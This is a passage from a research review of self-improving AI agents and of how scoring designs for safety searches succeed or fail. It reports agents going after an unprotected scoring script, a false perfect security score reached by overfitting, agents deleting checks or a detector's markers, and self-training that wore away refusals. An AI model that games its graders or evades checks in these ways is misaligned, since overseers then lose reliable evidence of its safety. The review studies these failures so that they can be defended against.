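This gives two nested loops. The inner loop trains a temporary copy of the model on one self-edit and tests it. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each passage and is trained on the one that helped most, so that it learns to write better ones. The copies are used only for testing, so the model does not learn the passages from them before the next round.

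Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop on Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 passages in each round. They then tested the model on new passages, first one at a time and then with 200 in a single training run.

| Training data | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the original model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
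| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Learning to write self-edits added 7.3 points over the original model's statements for single passages and 2.8 points for 200 passages. SEAL beat GPT-4.1 by 0.7 points on single passages, which is too small a lead to mean much, though matching a much larger model is a good result. The gains shrank with more rounds.

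Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles. A model with about a billion weights chose how to transform the example puzzles and how to train on them, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so this was an increase from 8 to 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-chosen settings, which succeeded every time.

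A self-edit can't earn a reward in SEAL just by sounding convincing, because the copy that trains on it has to answer the questions correctly. However, a false claim that no question covers doesn't lower the reward, and it enters the weights along with the rest of the self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own test questions when no others exist. That would extend the method to any text, but it would also bring back the problem of a judge that shares the candidate's errors.

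*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that both systems limit it to training data and settings and keep the update rule fixed. SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 tests in the two rounds would take four to six hours if run one after another.

Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting by updating the model on a stream of passages, keeping each update, and retesting the model on all the earlier passages after each one. Its accuracy on them declined gradually as the updates accumulated, but did not collapse. The reward covers only the newest passage, so nothing in the loop protects the model's memory of the old ones. They suggest changing the reward to penalise losses on earlier tasks. This would protect whatever those tasks measure, but not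 abilities that no task tests.

### Self-training and the loss of refusals

Shao and colleagues found that refusals fell in agents with frozen weights after changes to memory or workflow. They also tested models that train themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. They tested it on general and coding models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 or 14 billion weights, and all of them became less safe after self-training.

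They then ran the method for 200 training steps on the two smaller models. Every 10 steps, they measured how often the model responded safely to harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Safe responses became gradually less frequent, although the models' generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In their customer service simulation, by contrast, the agent's behaviour had changed suddenly after one refund. A gradual decline may be harder to notice because no single step looks like the cause.

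One explanation is that coding practice rewards complete answers and never refusals, so the model drifts towards complying. Another is that training overwrites weights that refusals depend on. Growing competence may also play a part, at least for the general models. These were base models, which developers have usually not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A base model may give a harmless reply because it doesn't understand the request, and a more capable version would then look less safe even if it refused just as often.

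That last explanation doesn't fit two other systems. AgentGen generates environments and trains on planning tasks within them. It started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which already followed instructions, and it also became less safe. SEAgent operates a computer and trains on the kinds of step where it recently failed. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. These comparisons don't show whether self-generated data is worse than other data. Testing this would require training the same models for equally long on ordinary human-written tasks.

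Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute Zero models with a short phase of safety training after its self-training. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Longer safety training might recover more, but it would take more computation, and the decline would probably start again if self-training continued.

### A model that edits its own weights directly

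In these systems, the model produces text and a standard training algorithm turns it into new weights. In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model had improved itself without any training, by writing programs that changed its weights, and described this as a first. A few weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had used a stronger model to edit a weaker one. According to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a Rio Times article from an automated newsroom, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

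Fan and colleagues used Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to 256 math practice problems and a Python workspace where it could read and change a copy of its weights. It could run the copy up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with those of the unedited model. The workspace blocked training, as well as changes to a few parts of the model, such as the layer that produces the final output.

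In the main series of eight sessions, the researchers reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not see. Once the model settled on an edit, the program tested it on 256 of these problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Three sessions ended with no edit because the model rejected everything it tried. In two more, the reserved problems showed almost no gain and the model withdrew its edit. The other three sessions ended in submissions, which Fan and colleagues tested on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each.

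| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems, in points (standard error) | Held-out accuracy (57.2% unedited) | Held-out gain, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 (1.2) | 57.8% | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Changes the output of one layer along a direction the model had measured | 6.6 (1.5) | 61.3% | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Raises the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 (1.2) | 63.8% | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

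Luck explains little of the best result. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so picking the best of three equally good edits would overstate its gain by about 0.7 points. But scores on the reserved problems poorly predicted which edit was best. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same score, and a developer who could submit only one edit would have chosen the one from session 2.

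Most of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers. The unedited model hit its 16,384-token limit on 33.6% of its answers, sometimes while repeating one sentence hundreds of times, and these answers counted as wrong. After the session 8 edit, it hit the limit on 26.1%. The change is useful, but the model may not have become any better at mathematics.

Fan and colleagues write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but this is because the three submitted edits happened to come in order of quality. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without a comparison between the two. If sessions 2 and 8 had run in the opposite order, the model in use would have lost 2.5 points. The procedure is closer to trying many edits on one model than to building each edit on the last, and repeated rounds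 of editing remain future work.

### Tests that miss the damage

Among the smaller models in the same family, the 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and in one message described itself as a text model without weights it could change. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and failed every problem in each of its 17 comparisons, but it kept adding edits until the end of the session, when it withdrew them all. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to 0%. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss.

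In a repair experiment, the large model's tests also accepted an edit that did damage. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. They told an undamaged version only that some values were corrupt and had it repair the broken copy. It found the matrix, limited the extreme values and raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The repair also worked on tasks with images, which the model had not used in its tests. But the edit changed 19 other matrices as well. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other changes had lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model had compared the whole edit with the broken copy, which solved nothing, so almost any partial repair would have passed. In the later sessions, the model had instructions to test the parts of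 an edit separately.

Changes to a model's weights are usually unreadable, but each of these edits is a short program that names the parts it changes, and a developer can undo it. Reading the program doesn't reveal its effects, though. For example, a developer can't tell from "raise this setting by 0.5 in 48 layers" whether the model will still refuse a request for malware.

Some of the model's edits weaken a direction in its internal states, the same kind of operation that researchers had used to remove refusals from language models. Such an edit could weaken refusals by accident, and the mathematics problems would not show it. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not safety. They recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety and confirm it before use. As of 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the results.

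## How the scoring design changes the outcome

A search may damage a property that it doesn't score, such as an agent's refusals. One remedy is to measure that property and use the result to help decide which edits to keep. Yu and colleagues compared many ways of doing this on one problem, building a coding agent whose code works and is secure.

### One number, several numbers or a floor

Yu and colleagues' first benchmark, SecRepoBench, gives the agent a real C or C++ project with a section of code missing. Ordinary tests check whether the replacement works. Another test runs an exploit, an input that attacks a known weakness, to check whether the code withstands it. The agent can't see the exploit while it works. The main score is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes both kinds of test. Each search used 30 tasks, and the researchers held out another 60. Gemini 3.6 Flash did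 the tasks and wrote the edits.

A search that scores agents only on whether their code works does not reward security. A weighted sum that includes security does reward it, but a less secure design can still score higher if its gains on other measures slightly outweigh the loss. A hard constraint sets a minimum level of security but does not reward improvement above it.

Harmony Harness, the system that Yu and colleagues propose, keeps the two scores separate. It maintains several scaffolds side by side, each with its own pair of weights, and replaces a scaffold $H$ only if a child has a lower value of

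$$g(H) = \max\big(\lambda_1\,(z_1 - f_1(H)),\;\; \lambda_2\,(z_2 - f_2(H))\big)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the scores for working and secure code, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the best scores seen so far on each, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights. A scaffold's shortfall on each measure is how far it scores below the best so far, and only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls counts. Suppose the best scores are 85 for working code and 80 for security, the weights are equal, and the current scaffold scores 70 on both, so its larger shortfall is 15 points. A child that scores 85 for working code and 60 for security has a higher average, but the search rejects it because its security shortfall is 20 points. A child that scores 72 on both replaces the current scaffold because its larger shortfall is only 13 points. When the search ends, it reports the agent whose worse score is highest.

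| Rule for accepting an edit | Working code | Secure code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Working code must improve | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security violations must fall | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| One objective per round, then the other | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Minimum level of security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Two separate searches, combined afterwards | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
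| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The search that accepted edits only for security raised security by 10 points but did not raise the share of tasks that passed both tests. Setting a minimum level for security hardly raised it, which fits the idea that a search stops improving an objective once it meets the threshold. Combining two scaffolds after separate searches did worse than searching for working code alone, because the two halves didn't succeed on the same tasks.

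These figures come from the tasks used in the search, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The lead over the weighted sum is two tasks out of 30 on the main score, but six on security. The two objectives also conflicted very little. In a run that used the separate scores without Harmony Harness's other features, one scaffold was the best on both by the third round. Yu and colleagues say the more important test would be a setting where security and working code do trade off.

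### Rules that reject regressions

Three other searches include safety in the score, with a rule to stop it from improving at the expense of useful work. All three need such a rule because an agent that refuses everything is perfectly safe against attack.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest rule, under which a new scaffold replaces the best so far only if it scores higher on safety and no lower on ordinary work. The search ran for 20 rounds on 15 tasks. The agent attempted each task normally and under five kinds of attack, such as false instructions hidden in a tool's output. The search ran each combination twice to reduce noise. It could edit a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of failures that earlier edits hadn't fixed, and a policy on tool use.

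*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is less strict. A child design must beat its parent's average reward by a set margin on the same tasks. The reward measures only completion on ordinary tasks, only safety on harmful requests, and both on tasks with planted instructions. The search then rejects any child that lets through new attacks, gives more help with harmful requests, or does much worse on ordinary tasks.

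*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent with a single number, the share of ordinary tasks it completes minus the share of attacks that succeed. An agent that refuses everything scores 0. With no defence, the agents in the main test averaged about 37, so refusing everything would have lowered the average. It would raise the score only of an agent whose attack success rate is higher than its task completion rate.

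| Search and test | Harmful outcomes before | After | Ordinary work before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHE, Agent-SafetyBench (attacks that succeed; tasks completed under attack) | 8.6% | 5.5% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
| SHE, AgentHarm (harm score; harmless requests not refused) | 19.8% | 9.8% | 77.9% | maintained |
| SafeEvolve, AgentHarm, Qwen3.5-4B (harm score; score on harmless tasks) | 56.5 | 16.8 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
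| SafeEvolve, AgentHarm, Qwen3-4B (same measures) | 35.0 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| EvoSafeHarness, direct harmful requests (requests that succeed; tasks completed) | 50.9% | 12.6% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| EvoSafeHarness, planted instructions (same measures) | 40.4% | 7.4% | 83.1% | 79.8% |

All three searches made agents considerably safer, and most of the losses on ordinary work were small. The SafeEvolve figures are for scaffolds with a frozen model. When Mao and colleagues also trained the model's weights, the first model's harm score fell further, to 12.3, but its score on harmless tasks fell to 71.3.

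Most of SHE's reduction in successful attacks came from the scaffold people wrote before the search began. On Agent-SafetyBench, 34.6% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 8.6% with the starting scaffold. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the results on that benchmark, so the same error in both roles could have looked like progress. Qu and colleagues also describe these results as "held-in", although they reserved 185 of the 200 tasks for final testing. AgentHarm is a cleaner test because the search never used it and a different model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

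The SafeEvolve tests may partly overlap with the tasks used in the search. Mao and colleagues generated their training tasks with language models, but their logs include attacks called "important instruction", and AgentDojo, one of their three test benchmarks, has an attack family with nearly the same name.

Each rule has a weakness. If SafeEvolve rejects an edit only when performance on ordinary work falls far below the parent's, ten accepted edits that each lower it by one point could together lower it by ten. Comparing every child with the original agent as well would prevent this. SHE's rule allows no measured fall, but measurements are noisy, so an edit with no real effect on ordinary work will look slightly harmful about half the time. The rule therefore rejects many good safety edits. Li and colleagues' formula lets a gain in safety offset an equal loss in ordinary work. Claude Sonnet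 4.6 already resisted most attacks, and its final scaffolds completed 3.4 points fewer ordinary tasks but allowed 3.8 points fewer successful attacks, which barely changed the score. SHE's rule would have rejected that trade.

None of these rules prevents an edit from making agents worse at work that the search tasks don't include. After SafeEvolve accepted an edit, its agents more often stopped safely without finishing the job. The increase was small, but users would notice this kind of change, and a rule based on average reward can accept an edit that causes it.

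### A perfect security score that meant nothing

Yu and colleagues also ran a variant of their search in which the model that wrote the edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any child that passed at least as many ordinary tests as its parent. On the 30 search tasks, the reported score for code that was both working and secure was 100%, compared with 46.7% for the unevolved scaffold.

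Yu and colleagues read the winning agent's logs and found that its code was not secure, even though the agent passed the test meant to measure security. They say the security didn't carry over to other tasks at all.

The paper blames the acceptance rule because it used a score from the same tasks that the editor was trying to improve. But that score came only from ordinary tests, so the rule can't by itself explain the rise in the security score. The raw error messages probably mattered more, since they could have shown the editor exactly how each exploit failed or succeeded. Changing the acceptance rule and the error messages separately would show which was responsible.

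The other searches they tested also overfitted to the search tasks, but less severely. When Yu and colleagues ran the DGM's published code with working code and security combined into one score, it repeatedly produced child agents tailored to the kinds of fault in the search set. One was written as if every task involved reading past the end of a buffer while decoding UTF-8 text. Another carried a fixed sequence of repairs for writing past the end of a buffer, and a third was built around a particular miscalculation of a buffer's size. Each approach worked often enough on the search tasks to raise the score but was useless on other faults. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had found no stored answers in their own DGM runs, perhaps because of their diagnosis prompt and because their tasks covered a wider range of faults than crashes in C code.

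To see how much of each gain was real, Yu and colleagues tested the final agents on two held-out sets, one with the same families of fault as the search set and one with new families. They did the same on BaxBench, where the agent writes the server side of a web application. Its search and test sets have 28 tasks each. The figures below are the share of tasks on which the code passed both tests, averaged over three runs.

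| Search | SecRepoBench, search tasks | Held-out, familiar | Held-out, unfamiliar | BaxBench, search tasks | Held-out, familiar | Held-out, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Meta-Harness, working code only | 56.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Meta-Harness, both objectives | 53.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 60.7% | 53.6% | 42.9% |
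| DGM, both in one number | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 57.1% | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 62.4% | 53.6% |

Meta-Harness, an earlier search, summarises an agent's results and then rewrites the whole scaffold at once. Both Meta-Harness and the DGM improved on the search tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks they scored about the same as before the search. On SecRepoBench, the DGM's security score rose 20 points during the search but did not improve on unfamiliar faults. Harmony Harness's score rose 36.6 points during the search and 20 points on unfamiliar faults.

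Scoring can account for only part of Harmony Harness's lead, because the system also has other ways to limit overfitting to a benchmark. It separates general edits from those that suit a single benchmark, and a separate operation rewrites or relocates rules tied to the benchmark. Before each task, a planning step chooses which parts of the scaffold to use. Adding this step raised the score on the two held-out sets combined from 58.3% to 76.7%. Yu and colleagues compared the scoring rules only on the search tasks, so it is unknown how much of the held-out advantage came from the separate objectives.

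The evolved scaffolds also worked on other benchmarks. The scaffold evolved on SecRepoBench scored 57.1% on BaxBench, against 42.9% for the unevolved one, and the scaffold evolved on BaxBench scored 70.0% on SecRepoBench, against 46.7%. Meta-Harness's scaffolds did worse than the unevolved ones when transferred in either direction. On CWEval, a set of 357 short programming tasks in five languages, the BaxBench scaffold raised the share of answers that were both correct and secure from 73.1% to 87.4%. Security rose by 15.5 points, while correctness fell by 2. The baseline on CWEval was a model that answered once, so some of the gain may have come from the scaffold's extra computation.

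Yu and colleagues judge security on tasks outside the search because every method they tested lost some of its security gain on unfamiliar faults, so a score from the search tasks overstates what the agent has learned. The failure happened even though real tests, not a language-model judge, measured both objectives. This kind of failure would produce a very high search score, so they don't base any claim on their own 93.3% for security. They rely instead on the held-out tasks, which neither the editor nor the selection step had access to, and on transfer between benchmarks, which an agent couldn't achieve by memorising one benchmark's faults.

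Harmony Harness still accepts children by their scores on the search tasks. Testing on held-out tasks shows whether that went wrong but doesn't prevent it during the search. Yu and colleagues say any acceptance rule, including their own, needs this kind of check.

### Hidden graders and reviewers that never see the tasks

AIDE² hid the scores that decide selection, which is one way to prevent memorisation during the search. Hidden scores still steer the search, though, so agents can come to fit them over many rounds, and the search can lose behaviours that the scores don't measure.

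Li and colleagues instead had a language model review each new scaffold before it was scored. The reviewer starts with a fresh context and is given the proposed code and policy and a description of the deployment, but not the search tasks, the earlier results or the editor's reasoning. It looks for easy ways around each rule that keep the attacker's intent, such as renaming or moving a file or rewording an instruction. If a rule fails because it depends on a particular name, the scaffold goes back to the editor for revision.

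A test of the reviewer repeated three searches without it, one in each of three areas of work, with Kimi K2.5 as the agent's model. The score, in points, is ordinary tasks completed minus successful attacks.

| Area | Search score with reviewer | Without | Held-out score with reviewer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecom customer service | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
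| Managing files on a computer | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Without the reviewer, search scores were the same or higher, but held-out scores were 19.5 points lower on average. Anyone comparing the two versions on the search tasks would have chosen the worse one. The evidence is fairly strong for so small an experiment, although each cell had only one search. The search scores come from only 30 tasks, and the two sets seem to differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is between the two versions on the same set.

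Li and colleagues then had a language model look for rules tied to particular names, without telling it which version it was reading. In the telecom search, the unreviewed scaffold protected personal data only when the agent called one of two named tools, so the protection would not have covered a tool that did the same thing under another name. The file-management scaffold had four such rules without the reviewer and two with it. Neither finance scaffold had any, so something else caused the gap there.

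In the file-management search without the reviewer, the editor identified on its own that the leading scaffold's main check depended on filenames, and it wrote two better versions that checked what an action would do. The search still chose the weaker one. The selection rule ranked scaffolds by score, then by attack success, then by tokens used, and the better versions lost on tokens because they ran more checks. A tie-break that might look harmless therefore led the search to reject a more general defence.

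Yu and colleagues use a similar reviewer to rate the risk that an edit fits only the search tasks, and the search rejects edits rated too risky. They don't show the reviewer the failure logs, because a reviewer shown a real failure can justify almost any edit that addresses it. To calibrate the reviewer, they planted overfitted edits in five real children. Some were obvious, such as a special case for a particular task number, and others were subtle, such as a rule of thumb that held only for the search set's mix of faults. They also planted useful edits that look suspicious, since a reviewer that rejected those would do more harm than good. They acknowledge that the test covers only the kinds of overfitting they thought of.

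A general search doesn't make up for the lack of these features. When Li and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with a safety objective on Agent-SafetyBench, it scored 47.3 on held-out tasks, compared with 61.9 for their own system.

### Checks in code and parts that agents cannot edit

Harmony Harness catches some failures without calling a language model, by running three stages of fixed checks on every child agent before testing it. The program first imports every module and confirms that the evaluator can still start the agent. It then runs the agent with a scripted stand-in for the model, to see whether tool calls work and the loop ends. Finally, it checks that the child still contains every named check from its parent's self-tests, because deleting a failing check is the easiest way to pass the self-tests. A child that fails gets one chance at repair.

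Before an edit, the editor must also quote at least 24 characters from a log, and the program checks that the quote appears there. If the check fails and one retry also fails, the program drops the diagnosis and lets the edit proceed without it. This guards against invented evidence but not misread evidence, such as the legal moves that models cited in the *Phantom Guardrails* experiment.

Code checks work only for properties that someone can define exactly in advance. A program can confirm that a function for asking permission still exists, but it can't easily check whether a saved note causes the agent to answer on the user's behalf.

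Protecting the files that produce the score prevents the most direct form of gaming. When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed this protection as a test, the agent immediately targeted the scoring script, and the run reported 100% on every measure. In their normal set-up, each test runs in a container that has no network access and does not contain the solutions or the held-out tasks. The program copies the scoring files before every edit and restores them afterwards. The agent may rewrite anything in its own scaffold, but not the files that grade it. Yu and colleagues note that the Meta-Harness code has no such protection, so anyone who uses it has to add some.

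The earlier perfect score came from a run with all these protections in place. Nobody had tampered with the grader, but it no longer measured security. Protecting the grader also doesn't protect the evidence it reads. One DGM agent, for example, removed the detector's markers.

### Why a safety score becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to safety scores too. A general defence and a rule that blocks one filename get the same score if they stop the same attacks in the test, and the filename rule is usually easier to write.

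A safety score also reflects its designers' view of what counts as safe. One task in SHE's search asked the agent to download the best note-taking app onto the user's phone. According to the benchmark, the agent should recommend apps and leave installation to the user. The search produced a rule that blocks the agent from installing apps and another that stops it from claiming to have installed one. The second rule makes the agent more honest, but the first might annoy a user who wanted the app installed. The score on ordinary work would fall only if the search tasks included such a request.

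A search can remove safety measures even when its score includes safety. In one telecom search, Li and colleagues' system deleted a general safety policy because it lowered the score on ordinary tasks by 10 points and more specific checks already stopped every attack it stopped. They interpret this as a sign that the search keeps a few general rules instead of accumulating patches, and the result was good on the held-out tasks. But the general policy may also have covered harms that the benchmark didn't test.

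Attackers adapt, but the attacks in a search set stay the same. To test this, Li and colleagues froze one finished scaffold and let a language model revise the attacks on it up to 16 times per task, using the agent's replies. The number of tasks on which an attack had succeeded rose from three to five out of 28 (10.7% to 17.9%), so the defence held up fairly well, although the sample is small. Adding new attacks during the search would make memorising old ones less useful, much as HERA's search added new pairs of tasks that the agent got wrong. The agents could still come to fit patterns in how the new attacks are generated.

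These are reasons to keep some safety measurements out of the search. The search can't optimise for a test that never affects selection, so such a test shows whether a rise in the safety score reflects safer behaviour. It works best if it is a different kind of test from the search tasks. New programming problems could not reveal that the AFlow workflow refused less often, and in Yu and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar faults exposed losses that familiar ones partly hid.

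Held-out tasks are hard to keep separate from selection. Suppose developers run ten searches, test each winner on the same 60 held-out tasks, and release the best. If all ten agents truly solve 70% of such tasks, the best will appear to solve about 79% through luck alone. The held-out tasks have then become part of the selection, even though none of the searches used them. Developers can avoid this by choosing among the winners with one set of tasks and measuring the chosen agent once on another.

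A test kept outside the search can reveal a loss of safety only after the search has finished, when the safer designs may be many rounds back. A designer who wants to protect against such losses and also measure safety without bias needs some safety tests inside the search and different ones outside it.

| Scoring choice | What it rewards | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for task success | Anything that raises the pass rate | Loss of unscored behaviour; gaming | On unfamiliar SecRepoBench tasks, Meta-Harness with this score did no better than the unevolved agent (Yu and colleagues) |
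| Weighted sum | The cheapest gain at a fixed exchange rate | Trading safety for task success, or the reverse | 70.0% on the search tasks, against 76.7% for separate objectives (Yu and colleagues) |
| Separate objectives | Progress on whichever objective is further behind | Memorising tasks on both objectives at once | 66.7% on unfamiliar tasks, against 36.7% without search, with other features contributing (Yu and colleagues) |
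| Minimum level of safety | Reaching the threshold, then task success | Any safety above the threshold | Security rose only 3.3 points (Yu and colleagues) |
| No measured regression | Safety gains that cost no measured work | Good edits lost to noise; harm to work that no task covers | Harm score on AgentHarm fell from 19.8% to 9.8% (Qu and colleagues) |
| Limits on large regressions | Higher average reward without a sudden loss | Small losses that add up | Harm fell for both models, but harmless work fell for one (Mao and colleagues) |
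| Hidden grade | Solutions that work beyond the public score | Behaviour that the hidden grade doesn't measure | Gaming fell from 55% to 32% in AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues) |
| Reviewer that never sees the search tasks | Rules that survive renaming and rewording | Overfitting that the reviewer can't recognise | Held-out scores fell 19.5 points without it (Li and colleagues) |
| Fixed checks in code | Children that run and keep their parent's self-tests | Anything that nobody can define exactly | Used in Harmony Harness without a separate test of its effect (Yu and colleagues) |
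| Evaluator files that agents can't edit | Nothing by itself; closes off changes to the grader | Gaming that leaves the grader intact | Without protection the agent went for the grader; with protection another variant still scored a false 100% (Yu and colleagues) |
| Measurements kept out of the search | Nothing, since they don't affect selection | Losses during the search, until someone runs the test | Exposed the DGM's 20-point security gain as worthless on unfamiliar faults (Yu and colleagues) |
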